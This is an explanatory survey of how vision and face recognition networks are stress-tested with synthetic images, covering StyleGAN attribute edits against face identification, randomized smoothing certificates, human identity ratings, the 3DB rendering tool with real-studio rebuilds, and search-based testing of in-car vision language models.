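StyleGAN turns a latent code w, a list of 512 numbers, into an image G(w). Moving the code in certain directions changes the face in a recognizable way, although no single number has an obvious meaning. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) describe a common way to find these directions. They generated 100,000 faces, used a classifier to label each one by gender and race, and fitted a flat boundary between the codes of, for example, male and female faces. Moving a code at right angles to that boundary makes the face look more male or more female.

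Pérez and colleagues took five ready-made directions, for pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. An edited face is

G(w + δ₁v₁ + δ₂v₂ + δ₃v₃ + δ₄v₄ + δ₅v₅)

where each v is a direction and each δ is the distance moved along it. The search therefore adjusts five numbers instead of 512.

The directions are not fully independent. If older people wear glasses more often in the training photographs, moving a code towards "eyeglasses" may also add a few wrinkles. In FLAME, by contrast, a tester can turn the head and be certain the nose keeps its shape.

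### A budget for each attribute

Large moves along these directions eventually produce a different person, so Pérez and colleagues gave each attribute a budget, ε, the furthest it may move by itself. They chose the budgets by looking at many edited faces and judging how far they could go before the person seemed to change. The budgets are 0.5 for pose, age and eyeglasses, 0.8 for smile and 0.2 for gender. When several attributes change together, the edit has to satisfy

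(δ₁/ε₁)² + (δ₂/ε₂)² + … + (δ₅/ε₅)² ≤ 1

This region is an ellipsoid, a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions. An edit that changes pose by 0.3 and eyeglasses by 0.4 uses 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the whole allowance, so the other three attributes cannot change. If all five attributes use the same share of their budgets, each can use about 45 per cent.

The search is a version of projected gradient descent, a standard method for making pixel-level adversarial examples. It starts at a random point in the ellipsoid, calculates through both StyleGAN and the recognition network how each δ affects the recognition network's loss, and takes a step that raises the loss. If the step ends outside the ellipsoid, the search moves to the nearest point on its surface by dividing each δ by 1 + λ/ε², where λ is just large enough to reach that surface.

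Suppose a step ends at 0.4 for pose and 0.8 for smile. The sum is 0.64 + 1 = 1.64, which exceeds the limit of 1. A λ of about 0.12 reduces the sum to 1 and gives new values of 0.27 for pose and 0.67 for smile. Pose shrinks by about a third and smile by about a sixth because pose has the smaller budget.

### Failures within the budget

Unlike Ruiz and colleagues, who tested verification, Pérez and colleagues tested identification. They enrolled one generated picture of each of 100,000 invented people and attacked 5,000 of them. An attack succeeds if the network scores the edited picture as more similar to someone else's enrolled picture than to the original, with no match threshold. Accuracy without an attack is 100 per cent by definition, because an unedited picture is identical to its enrolled copy.

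When the search took ten steps from each of ten starting points, it found a failing version of 753 faces for a network trained with ArcFace, 1,154 for a FaceNet model trained on CASIA-WebFace, and 1,449 for a FaceNet model trained on VGGFace2, another collection of photographs. The table shows percentage accuracy under attack when the search could change all five attributes and when it could change only one.

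| Attributes the search could change | ArcFace | FaceNet, CASIA-WebFace | FaceNet, VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 84.9 | 76.9 | 71.0 |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6 | 88.7 | 86.2 |
| Age | 98.9 | 95.9 | 93.8 |
| Pose | 99.4 | 99.1 | 98.4 |
| Smile | 99.9 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| Gender | 100 | 99.3 | 98.7 |

Eyeglasses caused the most failures in every network. They also took the largest share of the budget in attacks that could change every attribute. Pérez and colleagues point out that people also find it harder to recognise someone who has just started or stopped wearing glasses. They suggest enrolling each person with and without glasses, or asking people to take them off.

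Gender's last-place ranking is less informative because its budget was only 0.2. A larger budget would presumably have caused more failures, but it would also have made more of the edited faces look like other people.

The five single-attribute attacks together succeeded against ArcFace on at most 6.2 per cent of faces, while the combined attack succeeded on 15.1 per cent. More than half of the failures therefore appeared only when the search could combine changes. Test sets that vary one factor at a time, such as CFP-FP and AgeDB-30, would probably miss these failures.

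Accuracy under attack also depends on how many people the system has enrolled. It fell from around 85 per cent with 5,000 people to around 70 per cent with a million, even though the same 5,000 faces were attacked. As in the police search, a larger database makes a wrong match more likely. The result may overstate the risk for real databases if StyleGAN's invented people look more alike than real people do, as those in ControlFace10k probably do.

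*StyleAT* (2026), which proposes training recognition networks on edited faces as a defence, found compelling evidence that an editing method called DiffPrivate adds imperceptible adversarial noise along with its visible changes. A network that fails on such a picture may be reacting to the noise rather than the visible changes. Such noise is unlikely to explain the failures that Pérez and colleagues found, because their search adjusted only five numbers, which leaves very little room to construct a pattern of pixels.

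### Two searches with very different results

The accuracy of 84.9 per cent depends on how extensive the search was. When Pérez and colleagues allowed one step from one starting point, ArcFace's accuracy was 99.2 per cent. It fell to 93.5 per cent with 20 steps from one starting point, and to 93.2 per cent with one step from each of 20 starting points. With 20 steps from each of 20 starting points it was 83.0 per cent, and they suspect that further tuning would lower it more. Adding starting points reduced accuracy about as much as adding steps, which supports the idea that restarts would have helped the face search by Ruiz and colleagues when it got stuck at the edges.

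They also tried the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest edit that makes the network choose the wrong person. FAB found a failing edit for all 5,000 faces, but most of these edits were large. For ArcFace, they averaged about three times the budget. Only 3 edits were within the budget for ArcFace, 10 for the first FaceNet model and 13 for the second.

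The first search had found 753 failures for ArcFace within the same budget, so for at least 750 faces FAB did not return the smallest edit that would work. A tester who ran only FAB could have reported that ArcFace withstood 99.94 per cent of attacks.

Part of the reason may be that the version of FAB Pérez and colleagues used edits a face toward one particular other person at a time. Using everyone enrolled as a target would have taken far too long, so they used ten targets per face. In smaller trials with five steps per run, the average edit was 22.1 times the budget with one target and one starting point, and 2.6 times the budget with 20 of each. Extra steps made little difference, which they take as a sign that the steps in their version of FAB are poorly chosen.

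Even a crude search proves that a network can fail on a face if it finds a failure there, but a search that finds none may have missed one that another method or more effort would find. Testers can measure how often a search misses failures by running it on faces where another method has already found them. Of ArcFace's 753 known failures, FAB would have found fewer than 0.5%. The two searches did rank the three networks in the same order, with ArcFace the most robust, so a weak search may still be useful for comparing networks even when its failure counts are far too low.

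### What a certificate guarantees

A mathematical certificate covers every edit in a region, so it doesn't depend on how well a search finds failures. Pérez and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which replaces the network with an averaged version of itself. To classify a face, the smoothed network adds random noise to the five δs many times, generates a picture each time and averages the probability the original network gives each enrolled person.

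Averaging makes the output change gradually. A small edit shifts the cloud of noisy versions only slightly, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Let p_A be the average probability of the most likely person and p_B that of the runner-up, and let s be the standard deviation of the noise for each attribute. The smoothed network gives the same answer for every edit that satisfies

√((δ₁/s₁)² + … + (δ₅/s₅)²) ≤ ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

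With p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.05, the right-hand side is ½(1.28 + 1.64) = 1.46. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 for every attribute, no edit shorter than about 0.37 in any direction can change the answer.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed network, so the original network may still fail inside the certified region. It covers only edits along the five directions, and only faces that StyleGAN generated. Because p_A is estimated from 10,000 noisy pictures, each certificate has up to a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

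Pérez and colleagues computed certificates for 500 faces and describe the share of certificates that covered the whole budget as remarkably low. *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, a later version of the study by Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, reports average certified radii of 0.67 for ArcFace and 0.58 and 0.53 for the FaceNet models, with equal noise on every attribute. The budget for smile is 0.8, so a ball with any of these radii leaves out part of the ellipsoid.

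They also tried noise scaled in proportion to the budgets and measured each certified region by the radius of a ball with the same volume. The average radius for ArcFace was 0.56, compared with about 0.46 for the budget ellipsoid. But faces with very large regions raise this average, and other faces still have regions that are too small.

The regions are small partly because ordinary training doesn't prepare a network for this noise, and partly because of the noise itself. Suppose its standard deviation equals the budget for each attribute. To certify the whole ellipsoid, the right-hand side must reach 1, which requires a p_A of about 0.84 if the runner-up has all the remaining probability. But in five dimensions about 96 per cent of the noisy versions lie outside the ellipsoid, where the face may no longer look like the same person. The network would have to keep giving the original name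 to pictures that, by the study's standard, may show somebody else. Halving the standard deviation puts 45 per cent of the versions inside, but p_A then has to be about 0.98.

The formula gives a sufficient condition for safety, so a face without a certificate may or may not have a failing version. The low certified accuracy therefore doesn't demonstrate that stronger attacks could fool these networks, although Pérez and colleagues say it does. For ArcFace, the search found a failing version within the budget for about 15 per cent of faces. For faces with neither a known failure nor a certificate, it is unknown whether one exists.

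### Whether it is still the same person

All of these failure counts assume that the edited face and the original show the same person. *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets* (2021) points out that when a network rejects an edited face, either the network is wrong or the edit changed the identity. The study found that edits to light and expression preserved identity well, but its worst errors with edited poses had enough altered facial detail to make it doubtful that the network was wrong. It suggests weaker edits and less extreme angles.

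A rendered head avoids this problem because both images come from the same shape and skin parameters, but it may not resemble a photograph closely enough. StyleGAN produces convincing pictures, but their labels are doubtful. Rendered heads are more useful to a tester who wants to prove that a network made a mistake, because their labels are certain. A developer who wants to find failures that will recur at a real gate may prefer StyleGAN's realistic pictures.

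Searching for edits that fool the model makes doubtful labels a bigger problem, just as searching a simulator's settings favours those that the simulator renders badly. ArcFace recognised 99.2 per cent of faces after one step from one random start, so most edits within the budget are probably harmless. But if even a small part of the ellipsoid contains edits that change the person, the full search will tend to find them.

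Pérez and colleagues showed randomly chosen examples of their failures. Most look like the same person, but some edits clearly went wrong, especially when the original StyleGAN face already had flaws or was a child's. Moving a child's face along the age direction changes many features at once. They also found that some large edits kept most of a person's features while some small ones did not, so distance in latent space is an imperfect measure of identity.

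Failures under a smaller budget are stronger evidence of weakness, because the edits are much less likely to have changed the person's identity. At a quarter of the original budget, ArcFace's accuracy under attack was 98.3 per cent, and the FaceNet models scored 95.4 and 93.3 per cent. That is about 85 failures for ArcFace and 335 for the weaker FaceNet model. At eight times the budget, ArcFace's accuracy fell to 4.1 per cent, below both FaceNet models. This drop may not be a fault, because a good network should stop matching a face once it has become someone else's.

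Some researchers use another face recognition network to check whether an edit has preserved the person's identity. *CLIP2StyleGAN* (2021) did this and added that a successful change of gender should be expected to affect identity. The check is nearly circular when used to label test pairs, because if the second network has the same weakness as the one under test, it will classify the edited face as a different person and the tester will discard a real failure.

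### Asking people

The obvious alternative is to ask people whether the identity survived the edit. *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023) edited faces to look more attractive, dominant or trustworthy, using a method that penalised changes to identity. Participants agreed that the identity survived in 73 per cent of pairs edited for attractiveness, 60 per cent for dominance and 86 per cent for trustworthiness. Pérez and colleagues made different edits, but if even 15 per cent of theirs changed the person, that could in principle account for every failure they found in ArcFace.

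Liang and colleagues built a test set around human ratings. They used EG3D, a generator that models the face in three dimensions, so they could change the pose by viewing the same face from another angle. An annotator kept 300 realistic-looking faces from 1,000 random starting faces, and an algorithm chose the 100 most varied of those. They turned each into six versions, a man and a woman for each of three groups labelled White, Black and East Asian. They then varied pose, lighting, age and expression one at a time, which gave 10,200 images.

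These formed 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and gender. Nine people rated each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" (scored 0) to "likely different" (scored 1). The team dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings, averaged the other five, and classified the pair as the same person if the average was 0.3 or less.

For example, trimming the ratings 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 leaves 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Their average is 0.25, so the pair counts as the same person even though two of the nine raters leaned toward different people.

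The raters generally agreed with the intended labels but disagreed on a significant number of pairs, which Liang and colleagues attribute to errors in the generated images or ordinary differences in perception. They call the ratings consistent, but the median standard deviation was about 0.3, more than one full step on a five-point scale. Individual raters therefore often disagreed with each other, and the average of five ratings is much more dependable than any single rating.

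With these labels, all three recognition networks in the study made the fewest errors on White faces. Changing the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.2 or 0.4 did not change the overall pattern. Pose and expression affected the networks more than age and lighting did. Because the team changed one attribute at a time, they can be more confident about what caused an effect than someone comparing photographs of different people, as long as each edit changed nothing else.

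Human labels also have weaknesses. People recognise members of their own demographic group more easily, and Liang and colleagues couldn't ensure that their raters came from different parts of the world. Raters may also have relied on hair, which often stays almost identical when two pictures are made from one starting face. And the best networks now outperform trained face examiners on photographs, so a network's answer could differ from the raters' because it detected something they missed. Researchers could settle such a disagreement about photographs by checking who was in them, but they can't do this for generated faces, because an invented person has no identity beyond what observers perceive.

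Pérez and colleagues could have used the same procedure with about 30,000 ratings, nine for each of their 3,356 failures. That is far fewer than the 432,000 pair ratings in the study by Liang and colleagues. Mixing in edited faces that the networks had recognised would show whether people doubted the failures more than the successes.

### When harder faces stop being realistic

Difficulty and realism eventually pull apart. Suri, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Adversarial Augmentation for Controllable Face Synthesis*, edited photographs from CASIA-WebFace to make difficult training images, using feedback from three recognition networks. Instead of looking for the hardest possible face, their method aims for a chosen increase in difficulty, d:

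usefulness = −| loss on edited face − (loss on original + d) |

Edits score badly if they are too easy or too hard, and in their experiments usefulness peaked at a moderate edit strength. Recognition stayed stable under mild edits and dropped sharply past a threshold, which they interpret as the point where hard faces become unrealistic. Their edited faces were also further from real photographs than randomly edited ones, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 73.9 compared with 57.4.

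When 63 people were asked to pick the most difficult face they could still recognise from sets with increasing noise, about 65 per cent chose one from the middle of the range. This fits the idea of a useful middle zone. However, the most expert participants typically rated an edited face's similarity to the original at only 2 to 3 out of 5, which is weak support for the claim that the edits preserve identity.

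The benefit for training is also uncertain. A network trained on equal numbers of real and edited faces scored 98.68 per cent on LFW and 84.65 per cent on CPLFW. A network trained on half as many images, all real, scored slightly higher, with 98.88 and 85.03 per cent. The study's main lesson for testing is that a search that always maximises difficulty may pass through realistic failures and return a less realistic face. A tester could save the least edited version of each face that the model gets wrong during the search.

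### Tests written in words

Newer generative models accept instructions in ordinary language, so testers are no longer limited to a few latent directions. In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) tested networks for driving and for rovers this way. Each test starts from a requirement, for example that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. An image-editing model then changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the vehicle in front.

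The method first makes broad changes to images, then compares the edited images that cause failures with their originals to find what the failures have in common. It then tests those features separately. Turning the vehicle green made the driving network break the rule in 39.7 per cent of tests, while blue did so in 11.3 per cent. The analysis also identified teal, which wasn't on the original list of colours. In images of Mars, a simulated dust storm made a terrain network miss large rocks in 2.4 per cent of tests.

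On average, 16.3 per cent of the tests revealed a failure, and 93.4 per cent of the edited pictures passed an automatic check that they still met the requirement's conditions. If the other 6.6 per cent had all produced false failures, they would account for about 40 per cent of the failures. The true share is probably much smaller, because the checking networks also make mistakes. When the researchers looked at pictures from the case with the lowest score, the conditions still held.

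Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, generate new pictures instead of editing existing ones. A language model adds an unusual detail to a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly", and a second language model filters out captions that read unnaturally. An image generator draws a picture for each remaining caption, and an object detector discards any picture in which it doesn't detect a dragonfly. The picture on which a weak classifier does worst goes forward to the next round, where the language model adds another detail to its caption. Across several test sets, accuracy fell by about 45 per cent for stronger classifiers and by about 23 per cent for models that answer questions about pictures.

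They also tested pictures generated from the plain captions, without added details, as a control. These reduced accuracy by no more than 1 per cent, so synthetic images as such were not the problem. Any simulated test would benefit from a similar control.

Their labels are less reliable. Seven people checked 699 generated pictures and agreed with the detector on 521. Of the rest, the detector had rejected 99 that did contain the object and accepted 79 that did not. Its reported precision was 84 per cent, so about one accepted picture in six lacked the object. The proportion may be higher among the pictures that the method selects, because a picture without a dragonfly, for example, is very hard to classify as a dragonfly.

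## Simulated failures rebuilt with real objects

The most direct way to check a simulated failure is to build the same scene and photograph it. This is possible with household objects but not with a StyleGAN face, because the person doesn't exist. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2022) chose some rendered scenes that an image classifier labelled correctly and some that it didn't, recreated them in a real room, and ran the classifier on photographs of them. In 85 per cent of cases, the classifier was either right about both the render and the photograph or wrong about both.

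### Looking for failures with 3DB

3DB is a program for testing vision networks on rendered scenes. A tester supplies three-dimensional models of objects and backgrounds and chooses what may vary, such as an object's pose, its surface or its distance from the camera. The program renders many combinations and records the network's predictions. Leclerc and colleagues used it to test a ResNet-18 that was trained on ImageNet and correctly labels 69.8 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs.

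The network did badly on a virtual coffee mug when the inside was visible, and the team noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee. To test whether this mattered, they filled the mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network's prediction was the same for every mixture at only 20.7 per cent of the viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. Adding water shifted its predictions towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle".

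The team's blog post, also called *3DB*, describes a check against existing photographs. Rendered mugs were harder to recognise from the side opposite the handle, and easier when the bottom rim was visible. In ImageNet's photographs, the network also struggled with mugs whose handle was hidden and with mugs seen from high up. This check takes almost no effort, but it works only for conditions found in existing photographs. A photograph taken from above may also differ from the others in background and lighting.

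### Eighty scenes in a real studio

For the physical test, Leclerc and colleagues made a virtual copy of a studio room. They took some objects from a collection that comes with three-dimensional models, and bought others online and scanned them. According to the blog post, they used eight objects. For each one, they chose five rendered scenes that the network got right and five that it got wrong, for a total of 80.

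They placed each object by hand, then lined it up using a phone app that laid a translucent copy of the rendering over the camera's view. The network's results matched in 68 of the 80 scenes, an agreement rate of 85 per cent. Some of the 12 mismatches may be due to slightly misplaced objects rather than unrealistic rendering, especially where the network was close to changing its answer.

These probably weren't the worst scenes a search could have found. In an earlier version of *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) say they focused mainly on average-case robustness, and their case studies used random or evenly spaced settings. Failures from a worst-case search might recur less often with real objects, because such a search tends to select scenes that the simulator draws badly.

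### What 85 per cent agreement means

Two proportions describe how well a rendering predicts a photograph. "Positive" here means that the network was right.

positive predictive value = share of scenes right in simulation that are also right in the photograph

negative predictive value = share of scenes wrong in simulation that are also wrong in the photograph

A tester looking for weaknesses mostly needs the negative predictive value, but the 85 per cent combines both. This invented split of the 80 scenes would produce it:

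| | Photograph right | Photograph wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering right | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Rendering wrong | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The positive predictive value is 90 per cent (36/40) and the negative predictive value is 80 per cent (32/40). Because the two groups are the same size, the agreement rate is the average of these values, 85 per cent. We can infer from that rate alone that at least 70 per cent of the simulated failures recurred in the real studio, since the two values must add up to 170 per cent and neither can exceed 100.

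Choosing equal numbers of successes and failures also makes 85 per cent more impressive than it might look. If the photographs had nothing to do with the renderings, the results would still agree in about half of the scenes, however accurate the network was on photographs. In a random selection of scenes, unrelated results can agree much more often. A network that is right 95 per cent of the time on both renderings and photographs would produce an agreement rate of

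0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

even if its errors on one told a tester nothing about its errors on the other.

However, the equal numbers don't reflect how common failures are, so the test can't show how many real failures the simulator would miss. Suppose the invented predictive values hold for 10,000 scenes, and the network fails on only 1 per cent of the renderings. Of those 100 scenes, 80 also fail in reality. Of the other 9,900, 990 (10 per cent) fail in reality. The simulator would have predicted only 80 of 1,070 real failures, or about 7 per cent. Most of the failures it reported would be real, but a tester couldn't treat the remaining scenes as safe.

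The sample is also small. If the 80 scenes were independent, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 76 and 91 per cent. But ten scenes with the same hammer aren't independent, so the uncertainty is greater.

### Metal objects and rendered accuracy

Renderings of the bowl, mug and sandal predicted results on the photographs better than renderings of metallic objects such as the hammer and drill. Leclerc and colleagues explain that ordinary scanning from photographs can't capture how metallic or reflective a surface is, and tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour. A bright patch on a scanned hammer would stay in place as the virtual hammer turned, whereas a real reflection would move. The team adjusted the surfaces by hand and suggests that more precise adjustment might raise agreement further. But each object had only ten scenes, so even a difference between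 ten matches and seven could easily be due to chance.

They also report the network's accuracy on rendered objects and on ImageNet photographs of the same kind of object. These are the figures for eight of the 16 kinds:

| Object | Renderings (%) | ImageNet photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 17.5 | 84.0 |
| Mug | 13.4 | 42.0 |
| Hammer | 65.6 | 54.0 |
| Drill | 63.3 | 40.0 |
| Banana | 96.8 | 82.0 |
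| Golf ball | 95.0 | 82.0 |
| Lemon | 100.0 | 76.0 |
| Baseball | 100.0 | 66.0 |

The gaps for the bowl and mug are very large, but they don't directly measure rendering errors, because the two columns differ in other ways. The first is for one model of a bowl, in simple poses on a white background, while the second is for photographs of many bowls in ordinary surroundings. The network might do just as badly on a photograph of that bowl against a white wall.

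The two columns have similar averages, about 69 and 66 per cent, which hide the differences between renderings and photographs for individual objects. The accuracy gaps are also a poor guide to the studio results. The bowl and mug have by far the largest drops in accuracy on renderings, yet their individual successes and failures carried over relatively well. The hammer and drill score higher as renderings than in photographs, but their individual results carried over less well. Correlations between synthetic and real test sets have a similar limitation, since they compare total scores and not individual failures.

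### Rendered car interiors rebuilt in a real car

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* includes a similar check with people in the scene. The tested systems, including two BMW prototypes, answer questions about a picture of a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. The simulator draws the driver using a body model learned from thousands of scans. Testers can set the driver's build, expression and clothing, the lighting, and the position of objects such as phones, luggage and a baby seat.

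The search is a genetic algorithm, which improves a group of scenes over many rounds:

1. Generate a group of random scenes and question the system about each one.
2. Score each scene by the total weight of the features that the system gets right. Most features count for 0.10, while gender, emotion, a cola bottle and a cola can count for 0.05 each.
3. Favour scenes with low scores, and scenes that differ from earlier ones.
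4. Make new scenes by changing a feature of an existing scene or combining features from two of them.
5. Discard impossible combinations, such as luggage and a child in the same place, and repeat.

A system that misses the seat belt and misjudges the driver's emotion scores 0.85. The table shows the percentage of scenes with any error and the percentage that fail at a threshold of 0.8. A scene fails at that threshold when its errors are worth about a fifth of the total weight.

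| System | Any error, search | Any error, random | Threshold 0.8, search | Threshold 0.8, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2 | 71.7 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0 | 38.2 | 15.2 | 1.5 |
| BMW prototype | 66.5 | 37.2 | 20.8 | 5.7 |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7 | 30.0 | 14.2 | 2.3 |

The search helps most in finding severe failures, which random scenes seldom produce. It raised the share of severe failures tenfold for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made no difference for MoonDream2, a small open model that got something wrong in every scene. These are 2025 systems, so the rates don't describe current ones.

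A typical run of the search against the lighter BMW prototype found about 370 failing scenes, compared with about 170 for random testing. Many of these scenes looked alike, so the researchers grouped the failing pictures by appearance and counted how many groups each method reached. Both methods reached nearly all the groups when the systems answered set questions. When the systems wrote free descriptions, the search reached 79 to 86 per cent of the groups and random testing reached 24 to 74 per cent.

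Failures grouped by appearance don't necessarily have separate causes. For Gemini and both BMW prototypes, the most common mistake was getting the direction of the baby seat wrong, which accounted for up to 45 per cent of errors. Hundreds of different-looking failures may therefore come from a few weaknesses.

### How many of the car failures recurred

The researchers chose 53 scenes at random from those that the lighter prototype had passed or failed, and recreated them in a real car. Two men and a woman of suitable height and weight played the drivers, and a doll played the baby. The work took up to six hours. Three people who hadn't helped to develop the method judged, by majority vote, that every photograph showed the same situation as its rendering.

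The prototype was right about a feature in both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong in both, 89 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than the 85 per cent for 3DB, although the figure is higher, because it counts each of 12 features separately and the prototype gets most features right even in a scene that it fails. If it were right about 92 per cent of features in each kind of picture, and its errors in the two were unrelated, the results would still match about 85 per cent of the time.

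The agreement rate could be 89 per cent even if no simulated error recurred in the photographs. For example, the prototype could get 8 per cent of features wrong only in the renderings and another 3 per cent wrong only in the photographs. That extreme is unlikely, but the study doesn't report what share of the simulated errors recurred, so its conclusion that failures "largely transfer" goes further than its evidence. A table separating features wrong in both pictures from those wrong only in the rendering would show that share.

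The mismatches help identify where the simulator is unreliable. Answers about the driver's gender, emotion and phone differed in only 2 per cent of comparisons. Mismatches were more common with luggage behind the front seats and with a black belt over a black shirt, which may be harder to see in a rendering. The prototype's answers also vary slightly when it receives the same picture twice. The researchers reduced this variation by running each picture three times and taking the most common answer, but it may still account for a few mismatches.

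They then tried to make the renderings look more like photographs by transferring the style of a real picture to them, and agreement rose by 2.6 per cent. Image-editing models could produce more realistic pictures, but in early trials they changed the position of the driver's arms or the camera angle, so the result no longer showed the scene the tester had specified.

### Why simulated heads are harder to check

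Leclerc and colleagues made virtual copies of real objects, so every rendering had a real counterpart. Ruiz and colleagues use simulated heads, which their paper describes as new faces that don't copy any existing person. To check a failure in the same way, they would have to find a real person whose head matches the simulated one.

Ruiz and colleagues concede that this is almost impossible, because shape and texture have so many dimensions. Suppose a person counts as a close match if they are within half a standard deviation of the simulated head on every setting. Even for a perfectly average head, about 38 per cent of people would match on any one setting, if the settings are normally distributed. With two independent settings the share is about 15 per cent. With the 60 shape and texture settings of the larger search, it is

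0.383⁶⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁵

There are fewer than 10¹⁰ people in the world. The heads the search finds are far from average, which makes a match even less likely.

A tester could avoid this problem by working in the same direction as Leclerc and colleagues. The tester would scan volunteers, put the scans into the simulator and look for conditions in which the network fails to match each person's virtual head. Each volunteer could then pose for a real photo under those conditions. This would check whether the renderings predict failures for real people, but it wouldn't show whether an invented long nose or tucked-in jaw causes the failures that the search attributes to it. A virtual copy made with FLAME and the Basel textures would also lack the volunteer's hair and fine skin detail.

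### A test with volunteers

Pose, lighting and expression are much easier to reproduce than the shape of a head. A volunteer can turn 60 degrees to the left, open their mouth and sit beside a lamp. A test based on these settings could check directly whether simulated failures carry over to photographs. It could run as follows:

1. Search over pose, lighting and expression, using many simulated heads, for conditions in which the network often rejects same-person pairs.
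2. Pair each of these conditions with a control that is about as unusual but that the network handles well in simulation.
3. Photograph every volunteer from the front, then in both conditions, in random order.
4. Compare the front view with the other two pictures, using a match threshold fixed in advance.
5. Compare how often the network rejects the same people in the two conditions.

Tests with real volunteers need a control. If a network rejects a third of volunteers who turn their heads 60 degrees under a lamp on the right, that may only show that turned heads are difficult to recognize, which testers already know. A suitable control might keep the 60-degree turn and move the lamp to the left. If the simulator predicts failures with the lamp on the right but not on the left, and photographs show the same difference, the simulator has correctly predicted an effect of lighting at that pose.

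The conditions should be ranges, such as a yaw of 55 to 65 degrees, because volunteers can't hold an exact pose. An overlay like the one in the 3DB app would help them line up, and software could measure the pose in each photograph. The tester should also leave out conditions in which people can't recognise the face either. Dong and colleagues similarly restricted their camera positions to views in which people could still recognise the object.

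Suppose 40 volunteers take part, with these invented results for one pair of conditions:

| | Rejected in control | Accepted in control |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected in predicted failure | 3 | 11 |
| Accepted in predicted failure | 1 | 25 |

The network rejected 14 of the 40 people (35 per cent) in the condition where the simulator predicted failures, and 4 (10 per cent) in the control. For 28 people the result was the same in both conditions, so they don't show which condition was harder. Of the other 12, the network rejected 11 only in the predicted-failure condition and one only in the control. If the two conditions were equally difficult, a split at least this uneven would occur about six times in 1,000.

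The number of people matters more than the number of photographs, because the network might reject a hundred pictures of one volunteer for reasons that apply to nobody else. The volunteers should also vary in age and skin tone, particularly since the simulator's textures come mostly from young Europeans.

The tester should set the threshold using real photographs of different people, for example at a false match rate of one in 1,000. The same threshold should then be used throughout, because choosing a separate one for each condition could hide differences between conditions. The tester should also compare photographs of different volunteers in the same condition to check for false matches.

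Testing 20 pairs of conditions, rather than checking a single prediction with one pair, could let the tester estimate how often simulated failures recur with real objects, a figure missing from the in-car study. The tester should choose all 20 pairs before taking any photographs and report every result, including predicted failures that didn't occur.
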